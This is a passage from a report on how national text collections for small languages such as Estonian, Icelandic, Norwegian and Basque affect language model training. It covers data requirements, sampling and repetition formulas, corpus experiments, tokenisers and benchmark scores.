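A company will probably ignore a small dataset that takes its engineers and lawyers weeks to prepare. Developers could help by saying what they want. In 2024 Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs was still asking them for a list of minimum requirements for the type, format, mix and amount of data. The experience of these countries suggests some of what that list should include.

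The data should be in a simple format. MODA asks for electronic text written and checked by people in connected prose, and excludes material that consists only of figures, charts or bullet points. A national corpus is rarely too large to transfer easily, but web archives are harder to move, and Vasiļjevs notes that they need to be stored close to the computers that process them.

A company's lawyers will want to know that whoever offers the text has the right to do so. A single licence for the whole dataset is easiest. When the terms vary from text to text, as in Estonia's corpus, each document needs its own licence label so that the developer's software can leave out texts the company isn't allowed to use.

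Taiwan requires its agencies to check that they have the right to release material before they upload it. They can release laws and official documents, which have no copyright there, and works whose copyright has expired. They can also usually license reports written by their own staff. Whether they can license a contractor's report depends on the contract, and if the report includes someone else's photographs or text, the agency must get that person's permission first.

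Documentation lets a developer judge a dataset without reading it. MODA requires a name, a description, the provider, the licence and the date for each dataset. A developer would also want to know how much of the text comes from the web, how much is machine-translated and whether anyone has removed duplicates. Without this information, the developer has to find out for itself or risk training on text it already has.

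Someone also has to answer questions. Miðeind did this for Iceland, and its staff could discuss tokenisers with OpenAI's engineers as well as supply text. MODA asked each local government to name a contact, while the European marketplace has separate legal and technical helpdesks. The contact is still needed after delivery, for example when an author withdraws a book or someone finds personal data that the software missed.

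Finally, a developer needs tests to see whether the data has helped. Iceland supplied its own tests, which also gave Miðeind an idea of how much text, and what kind, a model needs to improve in Icelandic. The ministry recommends difficult tests because their purpose is to find weaknesses. A country can translate some English tests by machine and have people correct them, but it can't produce tests of its own grammar and culture this way.

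The ministry would also like developers to report a single score that reflects both a model's average performance across languages and how much that performance varies. A model that scored 95 in English and 55 in Icelandic would then rank below one that scored 75 in both. If customers paid attention to such a score, developers would have a reason to look for Icelandic or Estonian text themselves.

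At present, the country usually has to approach the company. Iceland benefited from being early, and OpenAI could use Icelandic as a test case for methods that might work in other small languages. Countries that come later cannot count on as much help from a developer's engineers, so their data has to be easier to use without it.

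## How added text changes a model

A developer that accepts a national corpus still has to decide how much of the training run to devote to it. If a language's share of the run requires more text than the developer has, the model trains on the same documents several times. New text replaces some of this repetition, so its value depends partly on how often the model would otherwise have repeated the old text.

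### How a developer sets a language's share

A developer could sample every language in proportion to its text, but then the model would see very little Estonian. With equal shares for all languages, it might read the same Estonian text hundreds of times. A common rule lies between the two:

$$p_i = \frac{n_i^{a}}{\sum_j n_j^{a}}$$

Here p_i is language i's share of the training tokens, n_i is the amount of text the developer has in that language, and the sum covers all languages. The developer chooses a. At a = 1 the shares are proportional to the amount of text, and at a = 0 they are equal. The number of passes over a language's corpus is its share times the total number of training tokens, divided by the size of the corpus in tokens.

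Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens but has only 10 trillion tokens of English and 20 billion of Estonian.

| a | Estonian share | Passes over the Estonian text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.3% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 13% | 101 |
| 0 | 50% | 375 |

A real model is also trained on many other languages, which lowers these figures, but the smallest corpora are still repeated the most. In *UniMax*, Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) examined the settings of Google's mT5, which used a = 0.3. Over a trillion training tokens, those settings repeat the smallest corpora more than 100 times. This can lead to overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text. Chung and colleagues trained models of three sizes and tested them on Yoruba, the language with the least text in their corpus. With heavy repetition, the largest model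 clearly overfitted, while the smallest showed no obvious sign of it.

UniMax, a method for setting each language's share of the training data, limits the number of passes over any language's text. Languages with too little text for an equal share get the maximum number of passes, and the others divide the rest of the training data equally. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) compared several methods on a model with 8 billion parameters and found that UniMax set the best shares for multilingual data.

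If Estonia doubles its corpus, the effect on Estonian's share of the training data depends on how the developer sets each language's share. With proportional sampling, the Estonian share roughly doubles. It also doubles under UniMax, as long as it remains below an equal share. If the developer samples in proportion to corpus size raised to the power a = 0.3, it grows by at most 23%. If the developer's staff set shares by hand, it may not change at all.

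Frontier developers do not publish how much of their training data is in each language. For Llama 3.2, an open-weight model from Meta, *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates that 8% of the 9 trillion training tokens were in seven languages, an average of about 100 billion tokens each. All seven languages have far more speakers than Estonian.

Developers can also calculate each language's share of the training data. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) describes a method that predicts a model's loss in each language and then searches for the mix with the lowest weighted total loss. One way to choose the weights is to estimate how much text the world produces in each language. Estonian would then have almost no influence on the chosen mix, however good its corpus was.

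### Repetition and effective data

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how much repeated text is worth. Their law, on which Longpre and colleagues later built, converts repeated text into effective data, meaning the amount of fresh text that would teach the model as much:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

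U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15.4. The formula assumes that each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before, so the first few passes are almost as good as new text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. With more repeats, the effective data levels off at about 16.4 times the size of the corpus.

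The table applies this law to a training run of 15 trillion tokens.

| Estonian share | Corpus (billion tokens) | Passes | Effective data (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 20 | 3.75 | 70 |
| 0.5% | 40 | 1.9 | 74 |
| 2% | 20 | 15 | 204 |
| 2% | 40 | 7.5 | 252 |

At a share of 0.5%, the model trains on 75 billion tokens of Estonian regardless of corpus size. The original 20 billion tokens, when repeated, are already worth 70 billion new ones, so doubling the corpus adds only 5% to the effective data. At a share of 2%, the model trains on 300 billion tokens, and doubling the corpus adds 24%. Raising the share from 0.5% to 2% almost triples the effective data without any new text, a much larger effect than doubling the corpus at either share.

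The model improves more slowly than these percentages suggest. With the exponent Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, doubling the corpus reduces the loss due to limited data by about 2% at the smaller share and 7% at the larger.

New text therefore matters most when the developer also gives the language more weight in training, and it can be the reason to do so. A developer that makes at most four passes over a corpus could train on 80 billion tokens from the original corpus and 160 billion from the doubled one. The effective data would then double, from 75 to 149 billion tokens.

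Four passes became a common limit after 2023, but that may be too strict for a small language. Muennighoff and colleagues repeated their entire dataset. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), Sedova, Seto and colleagues repeated only the scarce text, such as German, and mixed it with fresh text, such as English. In more than 2,000 training runs, the best number of passes rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. That many passes over 20 billion tokens of Estonian would make up 2% to 2.7% of the 15 trillion, so a developer might be able to raise the share considerably with the text it already has.

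These models had at most 805 million parameters, and the larger ones overfitted after fewer passes. Too much repetition made them worse at the scarce language, whereas in the 2023 formula the benefit only levels off. The figure of 204 billion effective tokens for 15 passes may therefore be too high for a frontier model. If so, new text would be worth more than the table shows, because the developer could keep the larger share while repeating text fewer times.

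Sedova and colleagues also found that strict filtering can make a model worse. They compared models trained repeatedly on the best 1% of a set of English web documents with models trained on roughly the top 10%, a larger set of slightly lower quality. After 30 billion tokens of training, the loss was 2.80 with the smaller set and 2.33 with the larger one. An institute that discards all but its best Estonian text could weaken a model in the same way.

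### What repetition cannot supply

The formula counts tokens regardless of their content. If no document in a corpus mentions a court ruling, training on the corpus a twentieth time will not teach the model about it. Repeated training on council minutes and legislation also will not teach a model how friends talk to each other or how a novelist writes dialogue.

This matters because text in small languages often comes from a few kinds of source, such as religious texts, government documents and Wikipedia, as *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) points out. Experiments usually imitate a small language by sampling web text in a large one, as Sedova and colleagues did with German, and the sample keeps the variety of the original. Such experiments probably understate the value of adding a missing genre and overstate the value of adding more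 text of a kind the developer already has. The formula counts a million tokens of Estonian fiction the same as a million tokens of council minutes, but the fiction would teach most models more.

English text can partly make up for a shortage of text in another language. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained models on 200 million tokens of Arabic, with and without English, then worked out how much more Arabic an Arabic-only model would have needed to do as well. For their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, adding English improved predictions of Arabic text about as much as tripling the Arabic would have. On easy science questions translated into Arabic, it helped as much as having eight times as much Arabic, or 13 times with the best training settings.

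Their explanation is that the questions require facts that are common in English text but mostly missing from such a small amount of Arabic. Scores were still low. The best model trained with English text answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

A model can therefore learn chemistry in English and use it in Arabic, and presumably in Estonian. English text is much less likely to contain Estonian case law or local history. It also helped less with predicting the language itself, so national text is most valuable for teaching a model the language and knowledge of the country.

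### Which languages help and what they cost

Languages other than English can help too, but developers have to choose them carefully. Longpre and colleagues measured transfer by training one model on a single language for 42 billion tokens and another on an equal mix of that language and a second one. If the mixed model needed exactly twice as many tokens to reach the same loss, the second language had neither helped nor hurt, and the pair scored zero. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, so the second language hurt slightly on average.

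Adding French text helps a model with Spanish about as much as the reverse, and the same is true of Russian and Ukrainian. The benefit is far less equal between unrelated languages such as Chinese and Persian. The researchers measured only 80 language pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (Foroutan, Teiletche et al., 2025) tests whether adding text in a large related language helps smaller languages more than adding English does. The researchers trained models on Slavic languages together with English, Russian or both. English and Russian helped the smaller languages about equally until they made up more than half of the training text, when Russian became slightly better. Using both worked best. By analogy, a model learning Estonian might do best with English and Finnish, in which case Estonia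 would benefit from the text that Finland collects.

Each added language also takes up some of a model's capacity. Researchers call the resulting decline in the other languages the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues describe it with the formula

$$L = B\,K^{\psi} D_t^{-\beta} + A\,K^{\phi} N^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D_t the amount of training text in each language. L∞ is the lowest possible loss, and the other letters are fitted constants. The fitted values are φ = 0.11, so more languages require a larger model, and ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own because the model also learns from the others. To cover four times as many languages equally well, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much training text in total. That is 32% less text per language, but training takes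 almost four times as much computation.

This formula assumes equal shares, which no frontier developer is likely to use. Foroutan and colleagues instead kept English at 40% of the training text and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400, in models with 3 billion parameters. When they sampled the other languages in proportion to the amount of text in each, the loss in English stayed at 2.68. When they gave the smallest languages extra weight, it rose slightly, to 2.71, and the loss in the other languages rose more. They attribute these increases largely to noisy text in the smallest languages. If they are right, a well-cleaned national corpus improves a model in that language and also lets a developer give the language more weight with less harm to the others.

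Adding more text in a single language displaces little other text. Raising Estonian from 0.5% to 2% of a 15-trillion-token training run displaces 225 billion tokens, or 1.5% of the run. But fifty languages at 2% each would fill the whole run, so a developer cannot give every small language that share.

Model size alone does not ensure good performance in a small language. In the dialogue games that Hakimov and colleagues used, Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, scored 31.5 out of 100 in Estonian, while Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion, scored 41.4.

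A national team that trains its own model must also choose whether to start from scratch or continue pretraining an existing multilingual model, which is called a warm start. In experiments with 2-billion-parameter models, Longpre and colleagues found that the warm start was better for runs of up to 144 billion tokens. Training from scratch overtook it somewhere between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Even ten passes over the Estonian part of FineWeb2 would total only 143 billion tokens, so an Estonian team would normally do better to start from an existing model.

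### How tokenisers split a sentence

The English sentence "We were supposed to go to Thailand" has seven words, while its Finnish equivalent, *Meidän piti mennä Thaimaahan*, has four. Ovcharov measured averages of 1.23 tokens per English word and 2.99 per Finnish word. At those rates, the English sentence would take about nine tokens and the Finnish one about 12, though actual counts for such a short sentence could differ. Tokens per word exaggerate the gap because a Finnish word takes 2.4 times as many tokens as an English one on average, while the whole sentence would take only about 40% more.

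Some tokenisers split words into more useful pieces than others. Gemma 2 splits the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" into four pieces (*vid*, *povi*, *dal* and *nist*) that are close to its meaningful parts, while Qwen3 splits it into nine, several of which are single letters. Llama 3.3 also uses only four pieces, although its vocabulary has 128,000 entries and Qwen3's has about 151,000. Ovcharov concludes that the number of entries suited to Ukrainian's Cyrillic script matters more than the total.

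According to Chung and colleagues, developers usually build a tokeniser's vocabulary from a sample of their training text, often with the same language shares as in training. A language with a larger share therefore tends to get more whole words in the vocabulary. National text can increase that number only if the developer has it before building the tokeniser.

Improving a model's handling of a small language need not make its English worse. *The African Language Tax* (2026) compared GPT-4o's tokeniser with an older OpenAI one. With the newer tokeniser, the average number of tokens per word fell from 3.14 to 2.26 in Yoruba and from 2.14 to 1.65 in Hausa, while English stayed at about 1.2. But large gaps remain. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) found 2.2 to 3.7 tokens per word in Czech and Polish, depending on the tokeniser.

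When a developer sets a language's share in tokens, the tokeniser also affects how much text that share contains. At the rates Ovcharov measured, 75 billion tokens hold 31 billion words of Estonian with the best tokeniser and 24 billion with the worst.

### Translated text, synthetic text and search

A developer that lacks Estonian text could translate English text into Estonian. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) cites earlier experiments, including some in Arabic and Indian languages, in which models trained on machine translations did as well on tests as models trained on native text. It also notes that nobody knew whether this held for larger models, and its own models had at most 774 million parameters. Many tests for small languages are themselves translations, so they may not reveal unnatural phrasing.

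Translation can supply genres that a small language lacks. A translated physics textbook, for example, would give a model Estonian terms for concepts it has already learned from English text. It would not show how Estonian schools teach physics, and a poor translation could introduce terms that no Estonian physicist uses. Translated text is therefore a reasonable source of general knowledge and specialist vocabulary but a poor source of idiom and local facts.

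A model can write synthetic text from native documents. Sedova and colleagues mention earlier work in which developers had a model rephrase web pages as an alternative to repeating them in training. A developer could turn Estonian council minutes into questions and answers, or into a plain summary for residents. The new versions would add variety and keep the local facts, but they could not add facts missing from the minutes. If the model often chose the wrong case ending, the text would also contain those mistakes, and a model trained on that text would learn them.

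Neither substitute helps much if the language's share stays small. Even if 20 billion tokens of synthetic Estonian were as good as native text, adding them to a 20-billion-token corpus at a share of 0.5% would raise the effective data only from 70 to 74 billion tokens.

A chatbot can also look facts up when it answers. This often works better than training when the facts change or appear in few documents, such as the current rate of a local benefit or last week's court ruling. But the chatbot can only use text it can search, which excludes most scanned books still in copyright and articles behind paywalls. Its answer can also misstate what is on the page, as Gemini's summary of the Hungarian article about dolphins did.

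Search does little to improve a model's command of a language, because a model with weak Estonian can find the right page and still summarise it in clumsy Estonian. Search also makes each answer more expensive, since the model has to read the pages it finds, and these take more tokens in Estonian than in English. A model searches only when something prompts it to, so it is unlikely to look up whether a phrase it has carried over from English sounds rude in Estonian.

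## Experiments that add or remove national text

To measure how much a country's books and newspapers help a model, researchers train one model with the text and another without it, then give both the same tests. Formulas that count tokens cannot measure this. Norway ran such an experiment in 2024 because it had to decide whether to pay for the text.

### Norway's Mímir experiment

In November 2023, Norwegian rights holders demanded compensation from the government for the use of their works in generative AI. The government told the National Library of Norway to measure what those works contribute. The library did this in six months with the University of Oslo and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), and describes the work in *The Mímir Project* (2024).

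The researchers built two corpora. The base corpus had 40.1 billion words, including Wikipedia, web crawls and works out of copyright. The extended corpus added copyrighted books and newspapers, for a total of 82.1 billion words. The base corpus still contained some recent journalism, because some newspapers had agreed to let the library use their text for language technology.

The team trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each, using about 270,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. Four were core models. The team trained two of these from scratch, one on each corpus, and started the other two from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model trained mainly on English. To find out which texts mattered, the team made nine more models by further training the base model on different selections of protected text, such as fiction or newspapers. The last four were the core models with further training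 on 5,000 examples of instructions and answers.

Each core model trained on about 160 billion words, which is four passes through the base corpus or two through the extended corpus. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' scaling law, the extra repetition leaves the base model with only about 5% less effective data. Any large difference between the base and extended models should therefore come from the kind of text rather than the amount.

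The table shows the average gain over the base model trained from scratch.

| Protected text added | Billion words | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the extended corpus) | 42.0 | 6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | 6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | 6.37% |
| Original (untranslated) books and newspapers | 22.4 | 5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | 3.22% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.40% |

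Adding newspapers alone produced almost the whole gain with about a fifth of the extra words. Adding fiction made the model slightly worse overall. The model trained on fiction wrote the most varied text but had the worst grammar and punctuation. The team called this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian novelist whose sentences can run on for pages.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages fiction. Every selection was used for the same amount of extra training, so the model trained on the fiction more than five times and the newspapers only about twice. The library also acknowledges that it lacked good ways to test creative writing in Norwegian, so fiction may have improved the model in ways that none of the tests measured.

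Some of the gains for individual selections, including the 6.37% for newspapers, may come from longer training. Those models trained for 10,000 steps more than the base model, which had stopped after 64,000, and none of the 17 models spent the extra steps on more of the base corpus. The figure for the extended corpus does not have this problem.

### What the average gain measures

The team tested the models on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills, including sentiment analysis, reading comprehension, translation and world knowledge. Each task has its own measure, such as the number of correct answers, how closely a translation or summary matches one written by a person, or how varied a text is. For each task, the team tried several prompts, with 0, 1, 4 or 16 worked examples, and kept the model's best score. It then averaged the scores within each skill and added up the nine averages.

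An average of such different measures is hard to interpret. A rise from 10 to 11 on a difficult translation test is a gain of 10%, while a rise from 80 to 81 in sentiment analysis is a gain of just over 1%, and the percentages don't indicate which change a user would notice. The average also gives readability the same weight as knowledge of the world. Keeping only the best score favors lucky results, especially on tasks where scores vary a lot with the prompt. The 6.73% shows that protected text helped, but a price per word based on it would be arbitrary.

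The library's rankings are easier to interpret because they do not mix the measures in this way. Among the models trained from scratch, the one whose training data included protected text ranked higher in all nine skills, and this consistency is better evidence than the size of the average gain.

### When training starts from an existing model

The advantage nearly vanished in the models that started from Mistral. The model trained on protected text ranked higher in four skills, the one trained without it ranked higher in three, and they tied in two. The library calls the difference very small and says it needs further testing for statistical significance. In the text of its report, the model trained without protected works leads in Norwegian language and the other leads in fairness and truthfulness, but the table shows the reverse.

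Training on instructions improved all four core models consistently, so the library concludes that the main advantage lies in the pretraining text.

The small difference between the warm-started models is the most important result for frontier developers, because their models, like Mistral, learn from a huge amount of English rather than from Norwegian alone. The warm-started models also performed best overall, so Mistral's earlier training helped more than the protected Norwegian text did.

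There are two plausible explanations. The Mistral model may already have been trained on protected books and newspapers, mostly in English, so the Norwegian ones had less to add. Or it may have been trained on so much text of every kind that more text, protected or not, brought little improvement. Mistral has not published its training data, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them, and the library lists the effect of that data as an open question.

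A team could tell the two explanations apart by repeating the warm start with a model trained only on openly licensed text, such as one of the models from Kandpal and colleagues. If protected Norwegian text then helped as much as it did from scratch, the first explanation would be right. If it still made almost no difference, the second would be more likely. The answer matters to rights holders because, under the first explanation, their kind of text is valuable and the developer has obtained it elsewhere.

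Norwegian authorities have mostly cited the positive result. In the payment agreement that followed, the National Library of Norway and Kopinor state that Mímir established the "substantial value" of protected material. Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, also reports in *Mímir project and training on copyright-protected material* that models trained on such material were better. These statements fit the results for models trained from scratch much better than those for warm-started models.

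*NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) reports that protected text has fallen substantially as a share of the Norwegian corpus at NorwAI, NTNU's research centre, while companies that work with the centre have supplied more text. The latest corpus, from early 2025, includes the permissively licensed part of Mímir's data.

### Adding Estonian and Swedish text

Both versions in Mímir's warm start trained on at least 40 billion words of mostly Norwegian text, so comparing them does not show whether national text helps an existing model. Experiments that compare a model before and after such training find large gains. *EstLLM* (Dorkin, Purason and colleagues, 2026) used the 2023 edition of Estonia's national corpus, essentially the one that Estonia offered to Meta, which came to 8.6 billion tokens after cleaning. The training mix also included about 27 billion tokens of English, code, mathematics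 and instructions, because a model that trains on only one kind of text tends to lose abilities it had before.

They continued pretraining two models with 8 billion parameters on this mixture. Meta's Llama 3.1 had learned mostly from English, while about 40% of the training data for Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities, was in other languages. Across eight Estonian tests, Llama's average rose from 54.0 to 69.5 and that of Apertus from 63.6 to 68.0. The average relative gains were 30.4% and 7.8%.

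Llama's score on Estonian national exams rose from 44.7 to 57.0. Users would probably notice the change, because *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) found that exam scores matched people's ratings of models more closely than scores on its other tests did.

Apertus started out better at Estonian than Llama and improved only about a quarter as much, which resembles the Norwegian result. But Llama ended up ahead, so starting ability cannot fully explain the results. Dorkin and colleagues suggest that the composition of a model's earlier training also affects how well it adapts.

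A version of Llama trained only on the Estonian text averaged 64.1, achieving about two-thirds of the full gain. It answered Estonian trivia questions as well as the version trained on the mixture, but its score for declining Estonian words fell from 58.7 to 48.2. Its average on English tests also fell, from 76.9 to 67.0. The model probably lost some of its general ability to work through test questions rather than its knowledge of Estonian case endings, since it had trained on billions of words of Estonian. Estonian students who compared the two versions' answers had no significant overall preference.

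Dorkin and colleagues also tested whether the national corpus was better than web text. They trained Llama on Estonian-only text from three sources and averaged the scores from seven tests.

| Estonian text | Billion tokens | Average score | Grammar correction | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.1 | 65.8 | 30.0 |
| National corpus | 8.6 | 62.2 | 72.1 | 45.6 |
| FineWeb2 | 15.9 | 61.3 | 71.6 | 41.9 |
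| National corpus and several web corpora | 19.1 | 59.6 | 59.0 | 43.4 |

The national corpus scored 0.9 points higher than FineWeb2 with little more than half as much text. The researchers found many poor-quality, machine-translated websites in FineWeb2. This is a good argument for governments to collect text carefully, although the lead is small.

A frontier developer already has the web text and wants to know what the national corpus would add. The last row comes closest to that situation. The combined text gave better results than FineWeb2 on five of the seven tests, including exams and trivia, but much worse results on grammar correction and declension. The combination also contained web text not in FineWeb2, so the national corpus may not have caused the gains or the losses. A cleaner experiment would add the corpus to FineWeb2 and change nothing else.

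Further passes over the Estonian text raised the average score of the model trained on the mixture by less than one point. The researchers therefore expect better or more varied sources to help more than repetition.

Newspapers can teach a model a lot about a country, as Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) found for Sweden in *Reading the News*. They started with 21.7 million articles from the publisher Bonnier News, where Borggren works, and kept 14.6 million (8.5 billion tokens) after cleaning. They then continued pretraining Ministral 3, a family of open-weight models from the French company Mistral AI, on them.

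In the first experiments, which used models with 3 billion parameters, training on the articles alone lowered the average score on six newsroom tasks from 39.7 to 37.0. When code, English and other Swedish text made up 30% of the mixture, the score rose to 41.5. The other Swedish text was especially useful for quiz questions, perhaps because it included Wikipedia, which has many facts that rarely appear in the news.

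They used this mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model. The best results came from training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. On a separate test of facts about Sweden, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the score rose from 20.6 to 42.2. The model also wrote better headlines and summaries, but it became worse at sorting articles by topic.

The same model's average on a general Swedish benchmark fell from 58.7 to 57.4. The benchmark's tasks include sentiment analysis and common-sense reasoning, which depend little on knowledge of Sweden. A developer who used only this benchmark would conclude that the 14.6 million articles had made the model slightly worse. Supplying tests along with the text, as Iceland did, helps developers avoid this mistake.

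### What a model loses when developers obey opt-outs

Another way to estimate the value of protected text is to remove it. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) started with FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of English educational web pages. They removed every website whose robots.txt file blocked at least one of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawling when its pages were collected. This removed 8% of the tokens.

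The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. The average score on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 42.5 with the blocked sites and 42.8 without them. When they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6, and differences this small are noise.

The likely reason is that other websites repeat what the blocked ones publish. After the removal, 0.27% of the remaining documents contained a 50-word passage matching a *New York Times* article, down from 0.35%. Some were personal blog posts that copied whole articles.

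Medicine was an exception. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites and trained it on 100 billion more, either with or without blocked medical sites. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 and on another set of specialist questions from 44.5 to 46.9. Models trained without blocked sites also did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead them.

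These results probably understate how much removing text would harm a model in a small language. Many outlets imitate or copy the *New York Times*, but a story about a council in southern Estonia may appear in only one newspaper. The large gain in Swedish facts suggests that much of what Bonnier's papers contain was missing from the model's earlier training data. Opt-outs could also remove up to 60% of Estonia's national corpus, whereas they removed 8% of the English corpus.

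On the open web, opt-outs have so far removed less text in other languages than in English. *Apertus* (2025), a technical report, describes removing blocked sites in the same way from FineWeb (English) and FineWeb2 (other languages), and records a larger loss of tokens in English. This may only be because fewer publishers elsewhere had changed their robots.txt files by then. The comparison also does not cover library archives, which crawlers could never reach.

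Mímir is the closest thing to an opt-out experiment in a smaller language. Training on its base corpus instead of the extended one is like training in a country where nearly every publisher and author has refused to let their work be used. This noticeably weakened a model trained from scratch but had a hardly measurable effect on one that started from Mistral.

### From small models to frontier models

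All of these models are far smaller than frontier models. The best evidence on size comes from Basque, which has no known relatives and so benefits less from transfer than Norwegian or Swedish. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Sainz, Perez and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters on about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque. They added English instructions that Llama had generated, so the main new material was the Basque text. The scores below are percentages of correct answers to questions in Basque.

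| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the Basque Country | 45.0 | 65.2 | 53.5 | 77.7 |
| Command of Basque | 34.1 | 52.8 | 43.6 | 68.0 |
| Knowledge of the wider world | 67.1 | 74.6 | 83.5 | 87.4 |
| Academic and professional subjects | 50.4 | 57.0 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Average of nine tests | 50.8 | 62.3 | 68.1 | 77.5 |

In the larger model, training on Basque text produced almost no gain in academic subjects, but larger gains in local knowledge and command of Basque than in the smaller model. English text can teach a model subjects such as chemistry, but not Basque grammar or the names of local poets. Before the training, the larger model was worse at both local knowledge and Basque than the smaller model was afterwards.

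This may also help to explain the small difference between corpora in Mímir's warm-start experiment. Many of Mímir's 28 tasks measure abilities that Mistral could have learned from English text, such as common-sense reasoning. A test mainly about Norway might have shown a larger difference, though the library's own world-knowledge category did not.

Larger models also learn more from text they see only a few times. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* articles, with four answers each. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model got 28.9% right when it had trained on the blocked sites and 27.5% when it had not, both barely above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o got 89.8% right without seeing the articles. Some of GPT-4o's score may come from good reasoning, but tests on such a small model cannot show how much a frontier model would lose if it trained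 without a newspaper's articles.

Other differences make the published gains larger than a frontier model would get. Estonian made up 24% of the main mixture that Dorkin and colleagues used, and the model was trained on it at the end of its training. In a frontier model, Estonian might make up 1% or less of the training text. Llama 3.1 was also weak in both Estonian and Basque before the experiments, so it had more room to improve than a current frontier model, which has probably been trained on most of the crawled text in both languages.

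The experiments are therefore better evidence of where a frontier model would improve than of how much. It would be most likely to improve on rare local facts and the finer points of grammar, and least likely to improve on general reasoning. The gain would also depend on how much of the national text the developer already had. This was not a concern in the Basque experiment, where much of the corpus came from the web.

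A frontier developer could measure the gain from a national corpus without training two complete models, by using the method that Fan and colleagues used for medical text. The developer would take a partly trained model and finish its training twice, once with the corpus and once with the same amount of other text in that language. Without this control, the results would only show that more text in the language helps. OpenAI has not published such a comparison for Icelandic, and Iceland could reasonably ask for one in return for its next delivery of text.

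## How well frontier models now handle small languages

Without such comparisons from developers, outsiders have to judge frontier models by testing the finished products. On some written grammar tests, the best models now do about as well as fluent speakers, and they can solve competition mathematics in Icelandic. They are weaker at everyday phrases and often at local history and literature.

The newest published scores cover models from the first half of 2026 and earlier. Developers have released stronger models since, so current models would probably score higher in most cases, although a newer model is not always better in a small language.

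### Scores by skill

Some of the most detailed recent results are for Scottish Gaelic, which ranks only 104th among the languages in Common Crawl. *GaelEval* (Devine, Lamb and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on grammar, translation and Gaelic culture. An expert wrote the 120 four-choice grammar questions, and 30 fluent speakers took the same test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for grammar and culture, with instructions in Gaelic. For translation, it shows BLEU scores, which measure how closely the wording matches a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

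| | Grammar | Translation into Gaelic | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.3 | 65.6 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.2 | 71.5 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5 | 69.2 | 56.9 | 85.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.2 | 53.2 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45.0 | 62.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3 | 61.2 | 66.7 |
| Fluent speakers | 78.1 | – | – |

Gemini 3 Pro beat the speakers' average on the 120-question Gaelic test by about six questions. But the test seems to favour formal grammar taught in class. The 12 participants who had spoken Gaelic since early childhood averaged 70.9%, while seven advanced speakers, most of whom had learned it as adults, averaged 82.6%.

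The speakers did much better than the models on conversational language. They got 85% of the items on questions and tags ("isn't it?") right, compared with 50% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-5. On relative clauses, Gemini 3 Pro did better than the speakers, scoring about 80% to their 53%. Each category has only five to ten questions, so these figures are rough. If the pattern holds in larger tests, transcribed conversation would be more useful to these models than another collection of official reports.

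GPT-5 chose the grammatical Irish sentence 73.5% of the time in *Irish-BLiMP* (2025), compared with 90.1% for fluent speakers, though only three took part. Open-weight models did little better than guessing. These results predate Gemini 3.

Údarás na Gaeltachta, the development agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking districts, announced a public leaderboard of AI models' performance in Irish on 2 June 2026. According to University College Cork, the leaderboard uses five sets of Irish questions, including reasoning problems from the Leaving Certificate, the Irish school-leaving exam. Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that by the end of that month, Gemini models held the top three places, with Gemini 3 Flash first. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, were in the top five, and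 GPT-5 had dropped from second to sixth.

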